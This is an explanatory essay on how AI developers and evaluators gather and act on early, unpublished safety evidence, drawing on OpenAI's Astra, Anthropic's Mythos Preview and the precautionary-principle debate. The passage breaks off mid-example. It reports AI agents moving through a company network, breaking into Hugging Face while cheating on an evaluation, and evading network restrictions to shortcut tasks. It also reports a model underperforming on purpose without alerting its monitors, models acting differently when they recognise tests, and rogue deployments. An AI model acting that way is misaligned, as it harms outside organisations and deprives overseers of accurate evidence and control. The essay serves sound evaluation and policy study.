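# Acting on early and unpublished safety evidence about AI systems

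## What is early safety evidence, and who sees it first?

Companies that build advanced AI systems test each new model, the trained program at the system's core, for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Testing usually starts weeks or months before the public can use the model. A developer may therefore have reason to worry long before outsiders can examine the evidence, and before the developer itself is sure. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made one such worry public unusually early. Tests over the previous few days had shown a marked advance in the coding and hacking skills of Astra, an unreleased model. The night before the announcement, the company had concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

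"Critical" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer has said it will add protections. OpenAI defines its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, a company policy dating from December 2023. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI brought in stronger protections for Astra because its tests could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It did not claim in August that Astra had done so. This is a rule-out standard, under which protections apply unless tests can rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. A developer that follows such a standard takes precautionary action, meaning delay,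 restriction or added protection before anyone has established the danger.

### Unsettled evidence and unseen evidence

Many early findings are both provisional and unpublished, so the two properties are easy to confuse. Evidence is provisional if further testing could still overturn it, and unpublished if only some parties can see it. OpenAI's August finding was provisional but public. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 include an example of every combination of the two properties.

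The statement of 7 August was published while still provisional. By 1 September, OpenAI had published a settled answer to the same question. It reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that experts had watched the model break out of a hardened web browser and, separately, gain full control of a hardened operating system. The company now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

In a separate test, an internal benchmark built on 20 recently disclosed flaws, Astra also found and used two zero-day flaws in real software. The attack worked, which proved that the flaws existed. OpenAI published no details and began reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers, so the evidence was settled but unpublished. Security researchers call this practice coordinated disclosure. They first tell the people who can fix a flaw, then publish it later on an agreed schedule.

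The provisional and unpublished case is the most troubling of the four. On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity during a test of hacking skills. Responders traced it to AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) that had improvised a message board and were using it to move through the company's network. The staff on call decided the test could continue. In July, agents in OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The public learned of the June alert only on 26 August, from a technical report that Axios summarised in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but added that it was judging with hindsight.

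The distinction between provisional and unpublished evidence matters because the two problems have different solutions. More testing can settle a provisional finding, but it doesn't help outsiders who can't see the results. Publication lets them see the results, which may still be wrong.

### One model, from training to release

Who knows what about a model's safety depends on how far along the model is. The fullest public record of a single case is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and test results.

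The first evidence appears during training. For example, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview practised tasks by trial and reward (reinforcement learning). Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts, had an older model summarise them, and gave the summaries to researchers. The most notable finding was that the model sometimes got round network restrictions to download material that let it shortcut a task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Only the developer's own researchers see evidence like this, and even they struggle to interpret it. Anthropic wrote that it had been unclear how such behaviour would carry over to real use.

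Next, the company's own staff start using the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that this period lasted roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Mythos Preview. The signs from Mythos Preview's training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it kept a new model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, research leadership lifted the block, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

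Internal use produced kinds of evidence that the checks had not. Monitoring logs and staff reports together showed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions, in which the model took reckless steps to finish a task. Anthropic acknowledged that the 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviour. It also surveyed 18 people on whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher. One thought it already could, and four thought there was a 50% chance it could after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that follow-up questions would have lowered those numbers. A survey of 18 colleagues is weak evidence, but it addressed the serious question of whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research, at a time when the model had become too capable for most of the formal tests.

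Formal testing runs alongside this internal use. Pre-release evaluation means testing a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before the public can use it. A safeguard is a measure that makes a model harder to misuse or less likely to act harmfully, such as training it to refuse certain requests. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), described the main methods:

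- Automated tests produce scores. The model answers questions, or works as an agent on a task such as finding a hidden "flag" in a computer system.
- In red teaming, experts spend time with the model and probe what harm it could help with and how well its safeguards hold. They write reports more often than scores. Some look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful tasks.
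- Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

At Anthropic, in-house specialists write up the results, colleagues comment, and one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decides what they mean for the company's risk assessment. Developers run many of these tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual safeguards, to learn the most the model could do. The first people to see the evidence are therefore often studying a more dangerous model than the one the public will use.

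At this point, the developer may invite external reviewers, which are outside organisations that examine its models or unpublished evidence. Some are government bodies, such as UK AISI and CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations. In one outside assessment, an early version became the first model to complete one of the testers' private simulated networks from start to finish, but it failed on another that imitated industrial control equipment.

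These testers then have evidence that the public lacks, and they restrict access to it. Within AISI, only named staff who need to know can see it, and each company and test has a code name. AISI has tested models since November 2023, but the *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of the trends. The developer may not see everything either, because AISI wants to share enough for companies to trust its results without revealing its full methods.

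A few reviews do not depend on a release. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent part of early 2026 examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It first wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which of its non-public facts could appear in the public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies could also ask METR to remove text from the public version.

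In a restricted release, the developer gives a model to selected users before, or instead of, the public. Anthropic released Mythos Preview this way on 7 April, to organisations that maintain important software and for cybersecurity use only. It noted that its safety policy had not required a restricted release. Each partner can learn things about the model that Anthropic may not know, such as which flaws it finds in the partner's own code. Developers can also hold back part of a model in other ways. Anthropic later (2026) released one new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

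Most people first see any of this evidence at public release, and they see what the developer has chosen to report. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model and almost four weeks after its first warning. Within three weeks of release, OpenAI had expanded its account of how far the safety tests could be trusted and corrected scores on a health benchmark that it had set up wrongly. It also monitors the public version for unauthorised actions whenever the model uses tools. Once a model is released, users and independent researchers can start gathering their own evidence.

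### Risk before release

METR argued in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that merely possessing a powerful AI model or using it in-house can endanger outsiders. Someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Employees could misuse the model. The model could also pursue goals nobody intended during training or use, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's control. A test shortly before release comes too late for all three dangers. That timing suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, as with crash tests for cars.

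Delaney and colleagues, however, think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and may be harder. That weakens any claim that theft is a special danger of the period before release, but it doesn't undermine METR's point that the risk begins once the weights exist, which is before release. METR also granted that secrecy offers some protection and that testing before release remains necessary. It wanted developers to test earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, and to secure the weights, monitor internal use and tell the public how they make these decisions.

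In early 2025 this argument was mostly hypothetical, but the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 provided an example. According to Axios's account of the technical report, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, driven mainly by an internal research model. OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release that model, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had still not publicly named it by September. A safety check tied to release would therefore not have covered it. The break-in happened during a safety test, while the models were trying to cheat on an evaluation of their hacking skills. OpenAI had deliberately left its production safeguards off to measure those skills fully, and it later concluded that the safeguards would have prevented the incident. If so, the public was better protected from OpenAI's released products than Hugging Face was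 from the company's internal testing.

METR's own review supports the same conclusion, but more tentatively. METR judged that agents inside the four companies in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it robust against serious countermeasures. Part of the basis for judging this plausible remains unpublished.

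Internal use can also harm the public more slowly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release because companies use current models to help build later ones, which lets choices that no outsider can examine shape what the public eventually gets.

### The range of responses

A developer or a government that takes early evidence seriously has several options. They run here roughly from mildest to strongest.

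- More testing. At AISI a worrying result in quick automated tests, which take a few days, triggers one to two weeks of partly manual work. A worrying result there can lead to several weeks of expert red teaming.
- Added safeguards. OpenAI put stricter isolation and monitoring around Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) it estimated that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches.
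- Notifying a government. This costs the developer little at first, but it brings in a party that may have powers to compel.
- Restricted release, as with Mythos Preview. OpenAI likewise planned to open Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first.
- Delay. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks.
- Pausing training. After the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.
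- Withdrawal, which takes a model away from people who already use it. OpenAI deactivated the internal research model and cut off its researchers' access.

The order is approximate, since a long pause in training can harm a company more than withdrawing a minor product. Developers also often combine several measures. METR pointed out in a footnote that taking a model offline ends misuse by customers, and stopping internal use ends misuse by staff, but the weights still exist and can be stolen. OpenAI encrypted the model it deactivated.

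## How reliable are safety findings made before release?

Each of these responses depends on what a developer thinks its tests have shown. Pre-release tests can miss a real danger or suggest one that isn't there, and developers seldom know how often either happens. The conclusions "we showed it is dangerous", "we showed it is not" and "we cannot rule it out" also need quite different evidence.

### Three conclusions and the evidence for them

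To show that a model is dangerous, a developer needs a demonstration. If experts watch a model break out of a hardened browser, a failure on some other test does not disprove what they saw. But the demonstration has to be sound. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a standard test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a newer test with 20 recent flaws. Even after the expert trials, OpenAI had to use some judgement. It concluded that Astra could attack "many well-protected systems", while the full attacks it described involved one browser and one operating system.

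Showing that a model is not dangerous is harder than showing that it is, because the model may fail a test only because the test is poor. One method is to show that the model cannot do even an easier task on the way to the dangerous one. An older version of Anthropic's safety policy let the company rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research by testing the model against an earlier, less demanding checkpoint. The distance between the checkpoint and the threshold leaves room for error in the tests. This method no longer works once models can do the easier tasks.

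Developers say "we cannot rule it out" when a model passes the easy tests but nobody has demonstrated the dangerous ability. This finding needs the least evidence, and it reflects the limits of the tests as much as the model. Under a rule-out standard, it is still enough to trigger protections. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while stating that it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required the safeguards unless it had found the model to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The company said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

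Further tests do not always settle the matter. Announcing a revised policy in February, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models came out before such studies could finish. The company applied the safeguards anyway, but conceded that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act. A developer can use a rule-out standard to justify caution about its own model much more easily than to persuade anyone else.

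### How tests can miss danger

Evaluators can underestimate a model simply by stopping a test too soon. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. On several benchmarks, including the hacking ones, scores kept rising well past the usual stopping point. Newer models generally reached higher scores at the large budgets, so evaluators who keep a limit that was adequate for last year's model may miss much of what this year's can do. The researchers, most of them at UK AISI, deliberately used simple methods and treat the results as a lower bound. They want evaluators to report performance across a range of budgets, to indicate what a well-funded attacker could achieve as well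 as what almost anyone could afford to do.

Testers may also have an older version of the model than the one released. UK AISI tested two checkpoints (snapshots taken during development) of Mythos Preview, and only the newer one solved both of the institute's simulated networks from start to finish. A report on the older checkpoint would have been accurate but out of date by the time partners received the model.

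Weak prompting or tools can also hide a model's ability. UK AISI tries to draw out full ability by refining prompts, giving the model software tools, training it further on the task and getting round its safeguards. In an early account of this work, the institute said it was still a long way from claiming that it could draw out as much ability as a well-motivated person could. It also noted that outsiders may publish better tools or techniques after testing, which would make the model more capable than it was when tested.

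Models that can tell they are in a test pose a different problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI showed transcripts to separate copies of the company's GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The copies labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of standard tests and about 5% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

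A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic examined models' internal states instead of asking them. Anthropic found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a common coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for safety only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is some direct evidence that it does. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside testing group, in which a model acted covertly more often when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about its situation and less often when they introduced reasoning about being in a test.

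Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as P_T − P_D, where P_T is the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions and P_D is its rate under conditions like ordinary use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the developer claims that the rate in real use is no higher than 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the real rate is 5 + 20 = 25%, and the claim is false. Repeating the test would not expose the error, because every run takes place under test-like conditions.

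Some pre-release findings are more reliable than others. A finding that a model can do something still holds, because the model was observed doing it. A finding that the model rarely does it is weaker, and a finding that the rate is below a set limit may turn out to be wrong.

The extent of the problem is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leaves open how reliably future systems will recognise well-designed tests.

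A model could also deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could do this without being caught by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI was pushing the model to evade the monitors in these tests, so the result is evidence that Astra can do this, not that it tends to. In other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. Still, a low score with no alerts from the monitors is now weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

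### How tests can exaggerate danger

Test designers simplify real conditions, which can make attacks easier than they would be in practice. UK AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from its predecessors and had improved significantly on simulated multi-step attacks. But the simulated networks were vulnerable, and the journalist Tom Quinn pointed out that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes a similar gap between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and the real tasks they perform reliably.

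Efforts to avoid underrating a model can lead testers to overrate it. If testers refine their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, the score will overstate the model's ability, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. In one condition, McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and told it after each one whether it was right. This is fairly realistic for hacking, since an attacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked. It is less realistic for a hard science question, where a real user has nobody to check the answers.

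A correct finding may also matter little if people can already get the same help elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "marginal risk" for how much a model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Testers measure this by giving weaker public models the same task. If those models also succeed, the new model's success is poor evidence of a new danger. The comparison is fair only if testers put similar effort into each model. It can also make people complacent, because a series of models that each add a little risk can together add a lot.

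### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations, it claimed "a leap" in both finding software flaws and exploiting them. Sceptics answered that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and reached different conclusions about finding flaws and exploiting them.

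To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared models' scores with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to the review, the two had looked equal because some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and because several older benchmarks were so nearly solved that they could not separate strong models.

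Some of the index's scores came from the developers' own reports, and Epoch AI had to estimate the highest achievable score on certain tests. One benchmark, ExploitGym, turns off standard security protections, so success on it doesn't prove that a model can beat a defended system. The evidence for a jump is still good, because the jump appears across several tests and Anthropic's trials on real software also support it.

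The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Epoch AI found no benchmark for this skill that was hard enough to show further improvement, so it counted published vulnerabilities at 21 organisations. Reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

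Some evidence suggests that other models would have found the same flaws. AISLE, a startup, claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it unaided. The curl code library was a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was notably better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Those improvements save people time checking results, but they are smaller than "a leap" suggests.

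### Testing before and after safeguards

Developers can test a model with its safeguards or without them. A test without safeguards estimates the harm someone could do after stealing the weights or finding a jailbreak. A test with safeguards shows what an ordinary or hostile user can get from the product. Both results are lower bounds, because the testers may have missed a better prompt or a new jailbreak.

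Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that pre-mitigation or post-mitigation results alone can mislead. A model that refuses every dangerous request may look safe even though the theft of its weights would be a disaster. Safeguards that barely work may also go unnoticed in a model with little dangerous knowledge, which will matter when the developer puts them on a stronger successor.

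In a comparison of what companies had published, mostly about models from 2024, only OpenAI had reported both kinds of test in detail.

| Company and model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Results for a "low-refusal" version, without a precise definition | None |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | Results, but no specific refusal rates |
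| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One general statement on weapons risks; version unclear | Same statement |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | None | A brief check |
| DeepSeek, V3 | None | None |

Independent testers could not fill the gap, since they mostly had access to versions with safeguards. Bowen and colleagues had the same problem in their case study, so they estimated the models' underlying knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused. They then gave each model 39 openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. A knowledge test alone would not have shown this difference. The study is only a demonstration, as 39 requests is a small sample and the cut-offs for acceptable risk were arbitrary. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary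 of the work, sets the knowledge limit at 60%, but a limit of 80% would have made all four tested models acceptable on that measure.

Disclosure has since improved in at least some cases, but readers still need to check which version a number applies to. OpenAI's published exploit scores for Astra were measured with a special level of access for defensive work, not with the default product. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve therefore got past the model's own refusals, though this is not the failure rate of the whole system, because separate filters add another layer of protection.

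### How much a warning is worth

Even a fairly accurate test can raise more false alarms than true ones if few models are dangerous. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of models at a given stage are over a capability threshold. A test catches 90% of those models, and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
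| Over the threshold | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Under the threshold | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Of the 270 flagged models, 90 are over the threshold, or one in three. The flag is still informative, since it raises the probability that a model is over the threshold from 10% to 33%. A clear result lowers it to 10 in 730, or about 1.4%. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, a model flagged by both would have about a 69% chance of being over the threshold. The mistakes probably won't be independent if both tests share an unrealistic setting.

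The share of models that are over the threshold matters as much as the test. If half of all models were over it, the same single flag would be right about 82% of the time. That share can change quickly, so a flag that was probably a false alarm one year may deserve much more credence the next. Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold, one level below Critical.

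For real models, developers usually know neither the starting share nor the test's error rates. To measure these, developers would have to compare forecasts made before release with what happened afterwards. Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison for everyday misbehaviour in four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but made those for the three earlier releases retrospectively. For each release, they took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, had the newer model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They then counted how often the newer model misbehaved in real traffic after its release.

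For behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's standard tests, built from prompts that earlier models had handled badly, cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the standard tests 54%, which is close to chance. Exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, and its worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. It predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something in 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. The largest errors came in large part from differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers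 may be able to fix.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method that replaces OpenAI's private data with a public collection of old chats. This version correctly identified the better-behaved of two models about 64% of the time.

None of this measures how reliable tests are for rare catastrophes or for skills like Astra's. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of showing a failure that happens once in 10 million. Old conversations also contain few examples of what people will attempt once a more capable model makes it possible.

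## When is it right to act before the evidence is settled?

Developers rarely know the chance that a new model is dangerous, and studies that might measure it can take longer than the gap between one model and the next. Someone still has to decide what to do in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in what models can do could make it too late to reduce the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the drawbacks of acting early more severely, warning that early measures might do harm and that governments might entrench ones that don't work.

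The 2025 edition described two partial solutions. Under an early-warning system, new evidence of a risk triggers specific protections. Under a proof-of-safety rule, developers must provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. Neither settles the hard question of how much evidence should trigger the protections or count as proof. A rule-out standard combines the two by triggering protections when the developer fails to show that the model is below the threshold.

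Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but that waiting for conclusive evidence is not an option when the harm would be severe. DeepMind's approach is to work now on risks that seem plausible given foreseeable improvements in AI, and to defer the rest until there is more evidence. Deferring a risk is safe only if the evidence arrives before the danger does. DeepMind expects that it usually will, because AI progress seldom involves large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power grow steadily. But steady progress can still be too fast for the people who have to respond. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best systems get noticeably better every month, while a major law usually takes years.

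*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which is about the possibility that AI will rapidly accelerate its own development, compares waiting for certainty to buying home insurance once smoke is coming under the kitchen door. The comparison is right about when to act, but less helpful for deciding how much to give up. Insurers can set premiums from long records of house fires, and the policy pays out if the house burns. A developer that delays a model has no such record and can't be sure the delay will prevent the harm.

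### The precautionary principle and its critics

Environmental lawyers and philosophers have debated a similar dilemma for decades under the name of the precautionary principle. The best-known weak version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. It bars governments from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

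In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepted the weak form of the principle. He called it a truism, but a useful one, because interest groups sometimes demand unambiguous proof of harm before they will accept any regulation. He objected to the strong form, which he took to require strict regulation of anything that might endanger people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost.

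Sunstein objected that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no direction, because precautions have risks too. Slow drug approval protects some patients from badly tested medicines but deprives others of medicines that would have helped them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. The same problem arose in the 2001 US dispute over arsenic in drinking water. Lowering the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10 would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also worried that the expense would close some water companies and leave people to dig wells with even more arsenic in them. Anyone who tried to avoid every possible serious harm would have had to reject both limits.

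Sunstein thought that people find the strong form of the precautionary principle usable only because they look at one risk at a time. They also tend to feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and to fear new risks more than familiar ones. Early evidence about AI models encourages the same mistake. A red-team report may describe a possible attack in detail, but nobody can write an equally vivid report about the flaws that defenders failed to fix because they didn't have the model.

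Noah Sachs defends the strong form of the principle in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), treating it as a rule about who must produce evidence. In his view, it gives firms a reason to research the hazards of their products before harm occurs, without requiring anyone to eliminate all risk. His argument applies well to AI, because the developer controls the model and most of the tests, and may prefer not to look for hazards if its product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. But Sunstein's objection still applies if the standard of proof is so high that useful products cannot meet it. Developers' rule-out standards partly avoid this problem, because a developer that fails to prove safety has to add protections but may still be able to release the model.

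The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) limited the principle to a narrow set of cases. He started from a rule called maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is far too cautious, as an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates. Suppose one option will yield either 7 or 6, and another will yield either 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, which gives up a chance of 15 to avoid losing a single point. Gardiner therefore recommended maximin only when four conditions hold:

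- Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
- The people deciding care relatively little about any gains above what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Daniel Steel objected that such conditions make the decision easy. If a precaution requires almost no sacrifice and prevents a catastrophe, nearly every decision rule recommends it, so their agreement doesn't help with harder cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes even Gardiner's claim that his rule matches people's intuitions about the standard environmental examples. In AI, the conditions fit some measures much better than others. Anthropic's 24-hour hold on the internal use of Mythos Preview required little sacrifice and guarded against a danger of unknown probability.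 Keeping such a model from everyone for a year would be different, because many people would care about losing its help in fixing security flaws.

Steel's own solution is to require proportionality. Each version of his principle specifies a harm, a level of evidence for that harm, and a precaution. These must meet two conditions. "Consistency" means that a version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. "Efficiency" means that people should choose the least burdensome of the precautions that pass the consistency test. To set the level of evidence, they first choose a safety target, then find the least demanding level that gives a consistent rule.

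Suppose a company decides to withhold any model if there is a plausible argument that it could enable a catastrophic cyberattack. Someone might argue just as plausibly that withholding the model could lead to a catastrophe, because attackers will soon have something similar and defenders will not be ready. The company's rule would then recommend both withholding the model and not withholding it, so it fails Steel's test. The company could require better evidence than a plausible argument, or switch to a precaution that addresses both dangers, such as giving the model to defenders first, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Steel's test can identify a self-defeating rule, but it doesn't measure how likely either catastrophe is.

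Sunstein, like his opponents, wanted the response to match the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall (2011) added that a good remedy both protects people and produces evidence. The more evidence a remedy is likely to produce, the less people should need before adopting it. On this view, a restricted release needs less justification than a pause of the same length, because the selected users will learn something about the model while everyone else waits.

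### How much evidence is enough?

Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one risks being wrong. Philosophers of science call this inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how much evidence a scientist should require depends on how bad the mistake would be. We should want very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

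A simple formula captures the idea. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm it would do if it were dangerous and the developer released it without protection, and C the cost of protection that works. Protecting the model costs C whether or not it is dangerous. Releasing it unprotected costs pH on average. Protection is therefore the cheaper choice when pH is greater than C, or

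p > C/H.

If the harm would be five times as great as the burden of protecting against it, a 20% chance of danger is enough to justify acting. If it would be a hundred times as great, 1% is enough. Two people can therefore agree about what a test showed and still disagree about whether the evidence is enough to act on, because they weigh the harm or the delay differently.

The formula also explains why scientists and regulators can reasonably use different standards. Scientists usually take more care to avoid false positives than false negatives, since a false claim can mislead other researchers for years. For a regulator, wrongly believing a product is safe may be the worse error. A finding about an AI model could be too weak for a scientific journal and still strong enough to justify a delay.

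In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argued that these value judgments start well before anyone accepts or rejects a hypothesis. One of her examples was research on whether dioxins cause cancer, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which contained tumours. Whoever classifies a borderline slide risks either overstating or understating the danger. AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide how long to let a model work on a task, or whether an ambiguous transcript counts as deception. If they treat every unclear case as harmless, even a very cautious threshold will not correct the error.

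According to Steel, the most common objection to Rudner is that he confused accepting a hypothesis with acting on it. Richard Jeffrey (1956) thought that scientists should simply report probabilities and let other people weigh the consequences. Developers could learn from this, because a government can do more with "we think there is a 30% chance" than with "we cannot rule it out": it can apply its own view of the costs. But Jeffrey's proposal does not remove the value judgments that Douglas identified, since evaluators make them while estimating the probability. Readers would need to know how the evaluators handled the borderline cases as well as the probability they reached.

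### A worked decision

The formula covers a choice between protecting a model and releasing it, but a developer can also wait and run another test. Waiting is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision and the better decision would be worth more than the delay.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an early test has left a one-in-three chance that a model is dangerous, as in the earlier example of false alarms. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 30 units of harm, and each week of delay does 1 unit. Safeguards take six weeks to build and, for simplicity, work perfectly.

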